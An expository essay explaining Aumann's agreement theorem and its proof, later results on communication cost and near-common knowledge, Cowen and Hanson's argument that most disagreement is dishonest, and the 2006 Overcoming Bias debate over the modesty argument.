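# Aumann's agreement theorem and the modesty argument about honest disagreement

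## What Aumann's agreement theorem says and how it is proved

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability theory from Robert Aumann's four-page paper *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It concerns two people who start with the same probabilities, learn different things, and correctly revise their probabilities in light of what they learn. If their revised probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, in a strict sense that Aumann defined, then those probabilities must be equal.

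Real people seem to agree to disagree constantly. Two economists who have read the same studies, respect each other's judgment and have no motive to lie may argue for years over whether a minimum wage costs jobs, each knowing exactly where the other stands. Under Aumann's assumptions this could not happen, so at least one assumption is false of them. It is much less clear which one, or whether either economist is at fault. The argument over that question spans three texts, beginning with Aumann's paper. In "Are Disagreements Honest?" the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson used the theorem to argue that most human disagreement is dishonest, meaning that people break the standards of rationality they hold others to. In December 2006, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias over whether a person should therefore move their opinion toward the opinions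 of those who disagree.

### Priors, partitions and common knowledge

A person's prior is the set of probabilities they would assign before receiving any private information. Their posterior for an event is the probability they assign to it after taking that information into account. Two people have a common prior if they would assign the same probabilities when given the same information.

A person's information partition represents their private information by grouping together the possible worlds they cannot tell apart. Each group is called a cell. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, illustrated this with a stranger who is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Someone who learns only the stranger's sex has two cells, the men and the women, while someone who learns only the stranger's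 age has the old and the young. If the stranger is an old woman, the person who learned the sex gives "woman" a probability of 100 percent and the person who learned the age gives it 50 percent. In general, a person's posterior for an event is the share of their cell's prior probability that falls inside the event.

An event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aaronson retells a puzzle that shows how the higher levels can make a practical difference. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Both know that at least one forehead is muddy. Neither knows that the other knows it, because each child's own forehead might be clean, in which case the other would see no mud. A teacher then announces that at least one forehead is muddy and asks whether either child knows their own is muddy.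 Both say no. Each can then reason that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have known the answer, so their own must be muddy. The announcement told the children nothing new about the foreheads, but it let them work this out by making what they both knew common knowledge.

Aumann replaced the infinite sequence of conditions "person 1 knows that person 2 knows that..." with a single set of worlds. To build it, we start with the actual world and add every world that person 1 cannot tell apart from it. We then add every world that person 2 cannot tell apart from any of those, and keep alternating between the two people until the set stops growing. An event is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every world of that set. Each additional "knows that" corresponds to one round of additions. For example, person 1 knows that person 2 knows something only if it holds throughout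 every one of person 2's cells that overlaps person 1's actual cell. In the example of the stranger, the set grows to contain all four possibilities, so the two observers have no common knowledge about the stranger beyond what they had at the start.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that if two people have a common prior Pr, and it is common knowledge that person 1's posterior for an event A is q₁ and person 2's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

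Let P be the final set from the construction above. It consists of whole cells of person 1's partition, since the construction never takes in part of a cell and leaves the rest. Person 1's posterior is common knowledge, so it equals q₁ in every one of those cells. For each such cell C, then,

Pr(A ∩ C) = q₁ × Pr(C).

Adding this up over all of person 1's cells in P gives Pr(A ∩ P) = q₁ × Pr(P). P also consists of whole cells of person 2's partition, so the same addition over those cells gives Pr(A ∩ P) = q₂ × Pr(P). Since P has positive probability, q₁ = q₂.

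In an everyday version of the argument, if every class in a school is 40 percent girls, the whole school is 40 percent girls, so sorting the same pupils into sports teams cannot make every team 50 percent girls. Aumann published his theorem "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place.

The proof works whatever the evidence is. The two people may have learned entirely different things, and neither needs to know what kind of thing the other learned. But both sums must use the same Pr, which is why the proof needs a common prior. It also assumes that each person knows which worlds the other could tell apart. Aumann thought this involved no loss of generality, since a complete description of a world already includes how each person receives information there. A later philosophical paper, *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, questions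 a related assumption, that people know what their common prior is. The usual case for common priors supports the claim that rational people do update from the same prior. It does not follow that they know what that prior is, let alone that it is common knowledge between them. Without that common knowledge, person 2 may be unable to work out what person 1's posterior would be in a given cell.

### Four worlds and a conversation

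Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann showed this with an example of four equally likely worlds, a, b, c and d. Person 1 can tell {a, b} from {c, d}, and person 2 can tell {a, b, c} from {d}. The event whose probability they assess is {a, d}, and the true world is a.

| World | Person 1's cell | Person 1's posterior | Person 2's cell | Person 2's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
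| a (true) | {a, b} | 1/2 | {a, b, c} | 1/3 |
| b | {a, b} | 1/2 | {a, b, c} | 1/3 |
| c | {c, d} | 1/2 | {a, b, c} | 1/3 |
| d | {c, d} | 1/2 | {d} | 1 |

Person 1 knows that the state is a or b. Person 2's posterior is 1/3 in both, so person 1 knows it. Person 2 knows that person 1's posterior is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in every state. Each knows the other's posterior, and the two posteriors differ. This is consistent with the theorem because the posteriors are not common knowledge. Person 2 cannot rule out c, and in c person 1 would be unable to rule out d, where person 2's posterior would be 1. So person 2 does not know that person 1 knows person 2's posterior.

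The two people now announce their probabilities in turn. Person 1 announces 1/2, which gives no one new information. Person 2 announces 1/3. In world d person 2 would have announced 1, so it is now common knowledge that d is not the true world. Person 1 already knew this and says 1/2 again. This second 1/2 is informative, because in world c, with d ruled out, person 1 would have known that c was the true world and said 0. Person 2 can therefore rule out c, which leaves a and b, and moves to 1/2. They now agree, and their agreement is common knowledge. Only person 2's probability changed, so agreement of this kind need not mean settling on a number between the two starting probabilities.

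Aumann discusses such conversations at the end of the paper. Two people want the probability that a coin of unknown bias will land heads next, and beforehand they consider every bias equally likely. Each has made one private toss. The one who saw heads says 2/3, and the one who saw tails says 1/3. Each works out what the other must have seen, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that neither knows how many tosses the other made. Four tosses with three heads also yield 2/3, and four tosses with one head yield 1/3. Someone who hears "1/3" now cannot tell whether the other person made one toss or four (or more), so the first round of revisions may not make their probabilities equal. Aumann wrote that his result implies that the exchange will continue until the posteriors are equal.

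Aumann's theorem applies to people whose posteriors are already common knowledge, and it leaves open whether talking will get them there. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved that it will when there are finitely many possible worlds. As Aaronson explains, while the two opinions differ, someone's announcement must split a cell in one of the partitions, as person 2's "1/3" split {c, d} in the example. Ideal reasoners forget nothing, so a split cell never rejoins, and finitely many worlds allow only finitely many splits. When no further announcement would split anything, the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

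### How much talk agreement takes

In a talk, *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (2004), Aaronson reported that honest people do not have to tell each other nearly everything they know to reach rough agreement. He had tried to prove that they might, because he expected the conversation, though finite, to take longer than a human lifetime, which would explain why honest people disagree.

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives the full result. Alice and Bob share a prior and take turns announcing their current estimate of some probability. To come within ε of each other, with a chance δ of failing, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. That limit is a thousand messages for a gap of 10 percentage points and a 10 percent chance of failure, and a million for 1 point and 1 percent.

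The proof tracks the square of the latest estimate, averaged over all the worlds in the common prior. When Bob hears Alice's estimate and updates, this average rises by exactly the average squared gap between his new estimate and hers. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message therefore raises the average by more than δε². The estimates are probabilities, so their squares never exceed 1, and increases of this size must stop within 1/(δε²) messages.

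Each of these messages may contain a real number with endless decimals. Aaronson showed that two bits per message are enough, because Alice need only report whether her estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary eavesdropper who has heard the whole conversation but has no private information. The bound keeps its form, but he proved it with a constant of 3,072, which he did not try to make small. For 10 points and 10 percent, the bound is then about three million messages. He also constructed cases in which the simple method of taking turns uses nearly 1/ε² messages, while a method that deliberately adds noise to each side's reports needs only two.

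Such a conversation would sound very strange. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90. A person might hope to move him to 10 or 15 percent. By Aaronson's reckoning, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90 percent, though it could be somewhat higher or lower. If she could foresee that he would still be below her after hearing her out, she should already have counted his resistance as evidence.

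The bound has several limitations. The probability of failure is calculated from the shared prior, so both people expect to agree at the start, but they have no guarantee if the actual world is one that their prior makes very improbable. Aaronson noted that for particular pieces of private information, the number of steps can grow in proportion to everything the two people know. Agreement may also be temporary, since the theorem guarantees only that they come close at some step.

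Computation is the larger difficulty. An ideal reasoner must work out, for each possible world, what the other would have said there. Aaronson showed that limited reasoners can imitate this by sampling possible worlds. The computing time also doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε at 10 points and δ at 10 percent, that expression is already a billion before any constants, and a billion in an exponent is beyond any physical computer. He called the procedure impractical and expected that others could improve it. He ended a 2004 talk by concluding that people who disagree must have some reason besides a shortage of time to communicate. The theorem supports that conclusion, but the reason could still be a shortage of time to think.

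Aran Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, extended this analysis to groups of humans and AI systems that have to agree on objectives. Nayebi dropped the assumption of a common prior as too strong for such a group. In the later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the agents first exchange messages until they have constructed a common prior, then proceed as Aaronson's do. With N agents and M objectives, some cases require on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits whatever method the agents use. Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages needed also grows with the number of possible states of the world, unlike Aaronson's bound, which assumes a common prior. Nayebi concluded that people will have to settle on a short list of values for AI systems, because encoding all human values is intractable.

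### Agreement without accuracy

Aaronson asked only whether Alice's and Bob's estimates end up close to each other, not whether they end up close to the truth. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the conditions under which the agreed estimate is approximately correct as one question his result leaves open. A small example shows that Alice and Bob can agree exactly without being close to the truth.

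Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coins that have been tossed, and both are asked for the probability that the coins match. Whatever a person sees, the other coin is equally likely to match it or not, so each says 1/2. This is true in all four possible outcomes, so both posteriors are common knowledge before anyone speaks. The posteriors are equal, which is all the theorem requires. Repeating them to each other would teach the two people nothing, but if each said "heads" or "tails", both would know whether the coins match.

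*Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet 2011) uses an example with the same structure, in which two firms each know only whether they themselves are profitable and want the probability that they are both in the same situation. This version allows the prior to favour a match. Suppose the prior probability is 45 percent that both firms are profitable, 45 percent that both are losing money, and 5 percent for each of the mixed cases. Each firm then puts the probability of a match at 90 percent, whether or not it is profitable. The firms differ one time in ten, and in those cases they are worse off than if they were merely ignorant, because they confidently agree that they match when they don't, even though their agreement is stable and fully rational.

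So exchanging probabilities can convey less than exchanging evidence. In the four-world example, pooling everything both people knew would have left worlds a and b and a probability of 1/2, the same probability they reached by conversation. In the coin example, pooling gives certainty, but the conversation gives only 1/2.

### Nearly common knowledge

Perfect common knowledge is hard to achieve. Two people can easily come close by witnessing an event and seeing each other witness it, without working through each level of what one knows about the other's knowledge. But one of them might have misheard or might doubt that the other was listening, and Aaronson observes that people reason unreliably beyond three or four levels. The theorem would have little bearing on real people if it held only when common knowledge was perfect.

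Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that the result weakens only gradually when knowledge is replaced with belief to at least some degree p. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. If two people with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). The proof is close to Aumann's. Each posterior is an average over worlds, of which a share of at least p lies in one commonly believed set. It can therefore differ by at most 1 − p from the event's probability within that set, and the two posteriors can differ from that probability in opposite directions. With p at 99 percent, the gap is at most two percentage points. In the four-world example, the posteriors are common p-belief only for p up to 2/3, because person 2 gives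 that probability to {a, b}. The bound is then 2/3, well above the actual gap of 1/6.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, extended results of this kind to settings with a continuum of possible worlds and to conversations over a noisy channel. They too found that the gap between people's probabilities stays small when the departure from common knowledge is small. Slight doubts about who knows what therefore can't easily explain the stubborn disagreements of real life. Two people with a common prior and correct updating would need very substantial doubts of this kind to put 20 and 80 percent on the same event.

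### Aumann's own doubts

The remaining assumptions are the common prior and correct updating, and Aumann questioned both in the original paper. He took the case for common priors from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that differences in people's probabilities should come entirely from differences in their information, since people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for differing. Aumann allowed that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. Whether rational people must share a prior is still in dispute, and Cowen and Hanson's case depends on the answer. If priors can differ innately, the theorem does not apply. Aumann thought there would then also be little sense in trying to reconcile people's probabilities, because he considered this worth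 doing only as an indirect way of exchanging information.

Aumann did not think the evidence conclusive, because people who respect each other's acumen may still disagree strongly if they suspect each other of errors in arriving at their posteriors. He had in mind systematic biases like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described two years earlier. He also reported Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or does not fit what they already think. Someone who suspects such a bias has reason to discount the other person's posterior, but this does not explain why each should find the bias in the other rather than in themselves.

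## Cowen and Hanson's case that most disagreements are dishonest

Aumann left open whether two rational people could start from different priors. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) wanted to judge human disagreement without settling this question. They call a disagreement dishonest when it comes mainly from people breaking their own professed standards. Judging whether a disagreement is honest therefore only requires knowing which differences between priors people think are rational, whereas judging whether it is rational requires knowing which differences actually are. Someone can be dishonest in this sense while sincerely believing what they say.

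Cowen and Hanson argue that Aumann's conclusion holds even for people much less ideal than the ones he described, as long as they share a prior. Real people still disagree knowingly and persistently, so their priors probably differ. Cowen and Hanson think the best explanation is that each person starts out believing that they reason better than others, a belief people condemn when they notice it in someone else.

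### How ideal the reasoners have to be

Cowen and Hanson begin with two witnesses, John and Mary, who each look out of a window and see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary only wants to be right about the car, she has no reason to give her own glimpse extra weight just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight than John, both of them should give her glimpse more weight. If they are unsure whose eyesight is better, they should pool what they know about that too.

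John's and Mary's estimates of the car's age must be equal if it is common knowledge that John's is at least as high as Mary's, even if the exact estimates are not common knowledge. This can hold even if John and Mary are biased. Cowen and Hanson compare a person to a company with many irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive, who treats the employees' reports as data and tries to correct for their bias. The corrections will often be wrong, but two companies run like this would not knowingly issue conflicting statements. Likewise, a person with such a "rational core" could have many prejudices and still not agree to disagree. The comparison fails if the chief executive is biased, and Cowen and Hanson doubt that many people have a rational core that is reliably in charge.

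Limited time to think is a better excuse, which Hanson examined in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). A Bayesian wannabe tries to get as close as possible to an ideal reasoner's answers but cannot do all the calculations. Hanson showed that two wannabes who pass some easy consistency checks can agree to disagree about a question only if they also agree to disagree about the error in an estimate, averaged over all possible worlds. This average is the same in every possible world, so nothing John or Mary saw through the window affects it. Their disagreement about the car would have to rest on a disagreement about how well someone calculates.

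This rules out private information as the root of the disagreement, but not differences in computation. The trillionth digit of pi is also the same in every possible world, and two people with limited computers could honestly get it wrong in different ways. Cowen and Hanson reply that a person's conclusions depend on accidents such as their recent thoughts and their style of analysis. A truth-seeker who doesn't know which accidents help most should want to average over many of them, so Mary's opinion is useful to John even if she knows nothing that he doesn't. That seems right when John has no reason to trust his own thinking more than hers. When each believes they have such a reason, they again disagree about who reasons better.

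### Predicting the other person's next opinion

Suppose John says that the car is six years old and Mary then says three. In practice, Mary can usually predict that John's next estimate will be above three. Hanson (2002) proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that people with a common prior cannot publicly make such predictions. If it is common knowledge that Mary expects John's next estimate to be no lower than her own, she must expect it to equal her own.

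The proof averages over possible worlds, much as Aumann's does. Across the worlds consistent with their common knowledge, Mary's estimates, John's later estimates and Mary's forecasts of those later estimates all have the same average. The gaps between her forecasts and her own estimates must therefore average zero, so if none is negative, none can be positive.

Aumann's four-world example shows why the prediction has to be public. Person 1's probability is 1/2 in every world. In worlds a and b, person 1 expects person 2 to say 1/3, which is 1/6 below person 1's own probability. In worlds c and d, person 1 thinks person 2 is equally likely to say 1/3 or 1, for an average of 2/3, which is 1/6 above it, so the two gaps cancel. Person 1 can privately foresee a disagreement, but if person 1 announced "you will come in below me," person 2 would learn that the world is a or b and would also move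 to 1/2.

Hanson's theorem applies at any point in a conversation, while most theorems in this field describe the end, when no one has anything left to learn. It still holds if John learns something new before he answers. Hanson thought this would make the theorem easier to test, though "far from easy".

Cowen and Hanson say that laboratory experiments confirm that people predict the direction of each other's disagreement. They cite an unpublished 2004 manuscript by Hanson and William Nelson, but they do not describe its design or report any numbers. Hanson's publication list does not include the experiment, and it marks *Are Disagreements Honest?* as not peer reviewed.

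In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) tested whether people who start with the same prior end up agreeing, which is a related question. They had 48 students, in groups of six, bet on which of two categories an urn belonged to. Each urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of white and black balls. The category depended on the combination of the two majority colors, so information about one compartment alone was useless. Each student privately saw one red or green ball, and then everyone saw 14 more draws and bet after each one. Finally, the students saw the total of everyone's bets and could bet once more. If they had all been rational and had believed each other to be rational, these totals would have been enough to bring them into agreement.

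Disagreement persisted in 9 of the 24 rounds of this game. The students' own earlier bets had more than twice the weight of other people's in predicting their final bets (0.039 against 0.015), although the two should have counted equally. Most of the imbalance came from the roughly 20 percent of students who had favored one category after seeing a single ball, which gave them no information. These students gave their own bets over ten times the weight of other people's. For students who bet correctly at the start, the imbalance was small and not statistically significant.

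The students all knew what the urns contained, so they could not have had different priors about the contents. They behaved as if the other students reasoned worse than they did, as Cowen and Hanson would expect. But some of the others did reason badly, so a student who discounted the group's bets had some justification. The final bet also agreed with the majority of the earlier ones on 128 of 144 occasions, so in this simple setting the stubbornness came mostly from a minority of students.

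Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, studied prediction more directly. They told 202 online participants what earlier participants had thought of a factual statement, such as that rhino horn contains the same protein as hair. The earlier participants had then received a hint of known accuracy, and the new ones had to predict their average opinion afterward. Those who shared the earlier participants' starting opinion predicted little or no overall shift. Those who held a different opinion expected the others to move about 12 percentage points closer to their own view after a hint that was right 65 percent of the time, and about 17 points closer after one that was right 90 percent of the time. They still expected some disagreement to remain. However, the earlier participants never heard the new participants' opinions, so this does not test Hanson's theorem,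 and a perfect Bayesian would also expect only partial movement from someone with a different prior.

### Whether rational people can have different priors

Cowen and Hanson consider two other explanations for disagreement before they turn to priors. People might be lying, but most feel that they believe what they say in an argument. Or they might never have heard of the theory, but academics who know it well still disagree, even with each other. The remaining explanation is that people have different priors. A reader commenting at Econlib (2015) thought the argument should stop there, because if differing priors are why Aumann's theorem fails, nobody has to be dishonest. Cowen and Hanson would reply that whether the disagreement is honest depends on how the priors differ and on whether people approve of that difference.

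At one extreme, Harsanyi and Aumann held that no difference between priors is rational, because only information should make people's beliefs differ. Cowen and Hanson point out that it would be disturbing if two jurors' honest beliefs about a defendant's guilt depended on personal traits unrelated to the crime. The economist Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that there is usually no earlier time when people held beliefs without any private information. A theorist then reconstructs their priors from their present beliefs, and it is not clear why rationality should make these reconstructions match. Aumann replied that year, defending common priors on Harsanyi's ground that only information should make beliefs differ.

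The common prior assumption is meaningful despite Gul's point. If there are finitely many possible worlds, people's present beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet among them where it is common knowledge that each expects to gain. Cowen and Hanson add that a prior can describe what someone would believe if they knew much less, even if they were never in that position. But this only explains what it means to share a prior and doesn't show that a rational person has to.

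At the other extreme, one could hold that a prior is like a taste, which no one can criticize. Cowen and Hanson object that this would excuse almost any belief. One could treat a person on Monday and the same person on Tuesday as two agents with different priors, and then any sequence of statements, however incoherent, would count as rational. In *Rationality of Belief* (2004), Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler likewise argue that internal consistency is too weak a test to separate rational beliefs from irrational ones. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009), they argue that someone without enough information to choose a prior does better to admit it than to pretend to have one. This does not help Harsanyi much, because two people without priors do not have a common prior.

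Most people expect a person to keep the same prior through life but accept that different people may start with different ones. Cowen and Hanson doubt that such starting differences could directly explain most disputes, because people can hold detailed opinions on far more topics than their DNA could encode. But DNA could encode a general belief that one reasons better than other people, and this single self-favoring prior would produce endless disagreements. Moods, first impressions and the way a question happened to come up would push people's opinions in random directions, and the belief would keep them from correcting for it.

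Such a prior violates what Hanson calls indexical independence. John believes that he reasons better than Mary, but accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have believed that Mary reasons better. Once all the facts that may affect John's reasoning are settled, such as his education and intelligence, how well he reasons cannot depend on which of the two people he happens to be.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, developed a more general argument from where priors come from. If you learned that you believed fleas could sing only because an experimenter had altered your brain, you would have good reason to drop the belief. Hanson wanted to be able to ask the same question of any prior. Since everyone's priors are common knowledge in the standard theory, he introduced a "pre-prior", the probabilities a person would assign before learning which priors nature had given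 to whom. He then required a person's prior to be what they would get by updating their pre-prior on that news. For person i and any event E,

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E),

where qᵢ is person i's pre-prior and p₁ to pₙ are the priors that everyone received. Only person i's own prior appears on the right. Once i knows that prior, everyone else's priors are no evidence about E at all.

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first astronomer's prior probability that it is infinite is 80 percent and the second's is 30 percent. The first must then believe that an infinite universe is 80 percent likely given that the priors were assigned this way, and only 30 percent likely given that they were swapped. So the first astronomer must think that the size of the universe influenced who got which prior. Anyone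 who believes that a swap was equally likely in either kind of universe has to give up the difference between the priors. Ordinary genetics suggests that a swap was equally likely, because siblings inherit their parents' genes at random, regardless of the size of the universe.

The argument does not assume that people share a pre-prior. It applies only to those who think the origins of their own priors were nothing special, and it does not identify the prior they should share. One can also reject the requirement itself, since no one has ever held beliefs before having a prior, and it is not obvious why actual beliefs should conform to imaginary ones. Hanson partly addressed this worry by showing that the equation still holds when both sides take account of things people learned later, such as genetics. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the argument as "not clearly right" but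 as strong support for common priors if it is. In 2006, Yudkowsky disputed Hanson's appeal to symmetry. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a 2018 blog post, Hanson wrote that almost everyone who heard the argument seemed persuaded, though few people mentioned it when summarizing the theory of rational belief.

### The standard people hold others to

Cowen and Hanson's case requires that most people disapprove of self-favoring priors but have them anyway. It could hold even if Hanson is wrong about which priors are rational.

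Cowen and Hanson cite good evidence that people think well of themselves. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. To show that people disapprove of this, Cowen and Hanson point to everyday complaints about a school administrator who favors his own son for an award, or a manager who picks himself to give the important sales presentation. People usually object that the administrator or manager really believes his flattering judgment without sufficient reason.

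These complaints are weaker evidence than they look. Someone with a self-favoring prior would also object to other people's high opinions of themselves, because they would think those opinions were mistaken. So Mary's complaint that John overrates himself doesn't show that she accepts a rule that applies to her too. Complaints from bystanders who favor neither side are better evidence, but they may reflect a narrower rule. A person could condemn the administrator for having a conflict of interest and the sociologists for ignoring simple arithmetic, and still think that two careful economists who have read the same studies may each trust their own judgment.

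However, people also profess that one should stand by one's own judgment. Cowen and Hanson note that those who agree too easily are often shamed for lacking "the courage of their convictions". Several academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest. If many people openly believe in this standard, they are not hypocrites when they follow it, even if the belief is a bad one. The charge of dishonesty is most convincing against someone who dismisses an opponent as biased or overconfident without asking whether they might be so themselves.

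Cowen and Hanson think people break their own standard so readily because self-confidence is useful. Salesmen sell more when they believe in the product, and scientists may work harder on projects they overrate. People can also easily hide their overconfidence from themselves, because they can always blame the other person for a disagreement. Cowen and Hanson think the failure to seek truth is more basic than the self-deception, because academics who accept that disagreement is irrational keep disagreeing even after they have faced the issue. Some of those academics may not accept that the theory applies to them.

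### How rare meta-rational people are

Cowen and Hanson call people meta-rational if they are honest truth-seekers who form opinions as the theory of disagreement requires and have no self-favoring priors. Two meta-rational people might still disagree about values, but not because each trusted their own reasoning more than the other's. They should be able to recognize each other, because neither could predict which way the other's next opinion would differ from their own last one. Any dishonest disagreements between them should disappear after a long enough conversation.

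This gives a way to estimate how many such people there are. If N people each have long conversations with C others, there are CN/2 conversations. If a fraction f of people are meta-rational, the chance that both people in a conversation are is f², so the expected number of agreeing pairs is f²CN/2. With two billion people, one in 10,000 of them meta-rational, and 100 long conversations each, there should be 1,000 such pairs. With two million academics, the same fraction and 1,000 conversations each, there should be ten. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships that have an obvious alternative explanation. They concluded that only a tiny fraction of people can be meta-rational, unless meta-rational people can't tell who the others are.

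The formula assumes that people meet at random, but the expected number of pairs is the same for any network of acquaintances, provided that who knows whom is unrelated to who is meta-rational. If meta-rational people seek each other out, there should be more pairs. The assumption that the two people in a pair would recognize each other as meta-rational is more doubtful. A few exchanges give them little evidence, and even a long conversation may not touch on a topic where self-flattery would show. If only one pair in ten recognized each other, the 1,000 pairs would shrink to 100.

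The greatest difficulty is that someone has to notice these pairs. A thousand pairs contain at most 2,000 people, or one in a million of the two billion. Someone who knew 1,000 people well would have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of knowing even one of them. For the ten pairs of academics, someone who knew 1,000 academics would have about a 1-in-100 chance. So even if one person in 10,000 is meta-rational, it is not surprising that Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs. If the figure for academics were one in 1,000, there would be 1,000 pairs among them, and a well-connected academic could expect to know about one member. Their observation is therefore some evidence against a fraction of about one in 1,000 or more, but only weak evidence against smaller ones.

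Even then, they would have to know that the pair agreed. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2023), in *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*, found that the average participant in a simple belief-updating experiment underestimated how much they disagreed with others. Two friends who say they agree about everything may not have checked whether they do.

### What an honest person should do

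Cowen and Hanson argue that readers can escape the charge of dishonesty if they openly accept self-favoring priors and stop criticizing other people for beliefs that result from such priors. Readers who would rather be meta-rational should ask, when they disagree with someone, how sure they can be that they are much more likely than the other person to have a truth-seeking rational core in control at that moment. Being smarter or better informed matters mainly as a clue to which of the two is self-deceived.

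People who try never to assume that they are more meta-rational than anyone else still can't agree with everybody, because other people disagree among themselves, and there are many ways to define a middle position. Ideally, Cowen and Hanson would like a model of how people deceive themselves, which could be used to infer from people's stated opinions where the evidence lies. Until someone builds one, they suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as having a personal stake in the answer, getting angry, being unable to explain one's reasons, or being unwilling to hear the other side's. A person might then disagree only with people who show these signs more strongly than they do.

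Cowen and Hanson saw that someone who wants to keep disagreeing can misuse this advice by emphasizing whichever signs make the opponent look worse, and can pick different ones next time. They wrote that they had "no general recipe for how to proceed", and hoped only that recognizing the difficulty might make people a little warier of their own judgment when they disagree.

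## The modesty argument and the 2006 exchange on Overcoming Bias

Cowen and Hanson had no general rule for what an honest person should do about a disagreement. Two years later Hanson took the question to Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how people can bring their beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. The blog began in November 2006, and according to its *About* page, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. The two had been arguing about disagreement for years. In May 2001 Yudkowsky objected to an earlier paper by Hanson, arguing that rational people might exist but be so rare that they seldom meet. Hanson (2001) agreed in a mailing-list reply.

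### Disagreeing with David Lewis

The 2006 exchange started from a disagreement between the philosophers Peter van Inwagen, who believed that free will is incompatible with determinism, and David Lewis, who rejected this. In a 1992 paper, van Inwagen admitted that he found his own position puzzling, because Lewis was a formidable philosopher who understood every argument he could offer. His best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked, though he could not put it into words. He was confident only that a person can be justified in holding a philosophical view that equally qualified philosophers reject. His main aim was to criticize what he saw as a double standard, in which people demanded a kind of evidence for religious beliefs that they did not demand for their philosophical ones.

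Hanson's *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, posted on November 28, called this a clear case of bias. He said the same of Phillip Bricker, who rejected Lewis's view that every possible world is as real as ours. Bricker had written that the light of reason "shines on me and not on them". Hanson thought both men should at least have been much less certain.

Bricker replied in the comments that he had spent 16,000 words arguing for his position, and that most philosophers accept a principle that rules out Lewis's view. Hanson granted that this weighed in Bricker's favor, since one very smart person is more likely to have made a mistake than the great majority of philosophers. Hanson wanted people to ask who was more likely to be wrong, and to consider how many people held each view and how able they were. He did not object to disagreeing with Lewis as such. Bricker gave these factors some weight,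 but thought the evidence of one's own thinking could outweigh them, as the evidence of one's eyes can.

Yudkowsky thought van Inwagen was wrong to trust an intuition he couldn't explain, but that deferring to Lewis would leave him no less confused about free will. Yudkowsky saw the real task as finding out what in human psychology produces the intuition.

Nicholas Shackel defended van Inwagen on December 6 in *Reasonable Disagreement*. He argued that the reasons philosophers can communicate do not explain their disagreements, and that there is no cause to think them irrational. Part of each philosopher's evidence must therefore be insights they cannot communicate, or errors that feel exactly like insights. Shackel concluded that if neither philosopher has discovered an error through discussion, both may reasonably keep their views. This seems too quick, because if errors feel just like insights,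 van Inwagen knows that he or Lewis has probably mistaken one for the other, and Shackel gives no reason to think it was Lewis.

In the comments, Shackel added that the disagreement itself is an "idle cog", since adding "Lewis disagrees" to van Inwagen's premises neither supports nor undermines any of his metaphysical arguments. That is true, but the disagreement can still affect how likely it is that van Inwagen judged those arguments correctly. Someone who adds up a bill and gets a different total from an equally careful friend has a good reason to add it up again, even though the disagreement has taught them nothing about arithmetic.

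On December 10 the software developer Hal Finney posted *Agreeing to Agree* (Lehrer and Samet's later paper has the same title). Finney was struck that people will ruefully admit to being overconfident in general, but look for loopholes when they hear that Aumann's theorem says they should not agree to disagree. He found that knowing the theorem made him less committed to his opinions. He still disagreed with people sometimes, but he recognized that doing so required him to see them as irrational and biased.

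### Agreement as a goal

Yudkowsky's post on the modesty argument appeared the same day, according to LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* page. He defined the argument as the claim that when people have common knowledge that they disagree about a simple question of fact, each should move their probability toward the others'. If two people still disagree after discussing their reasons, they should keep moving until they agree. According to LessWrong's *Modesty argument*, the name comes from the idea that people should not favor evidence just because they gathered it themselves.

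This definition comes from a critic of the argument. Yudkowsky told Finney that a theory's advocates should be the ones to explain it, and asked Finney and Hanson to correct him if he had attacked a straw man. Finney thought he had. He doubted that anyone would defend the argument as stated, and gave a counterexample in which two people rightly move past each other's estimates.

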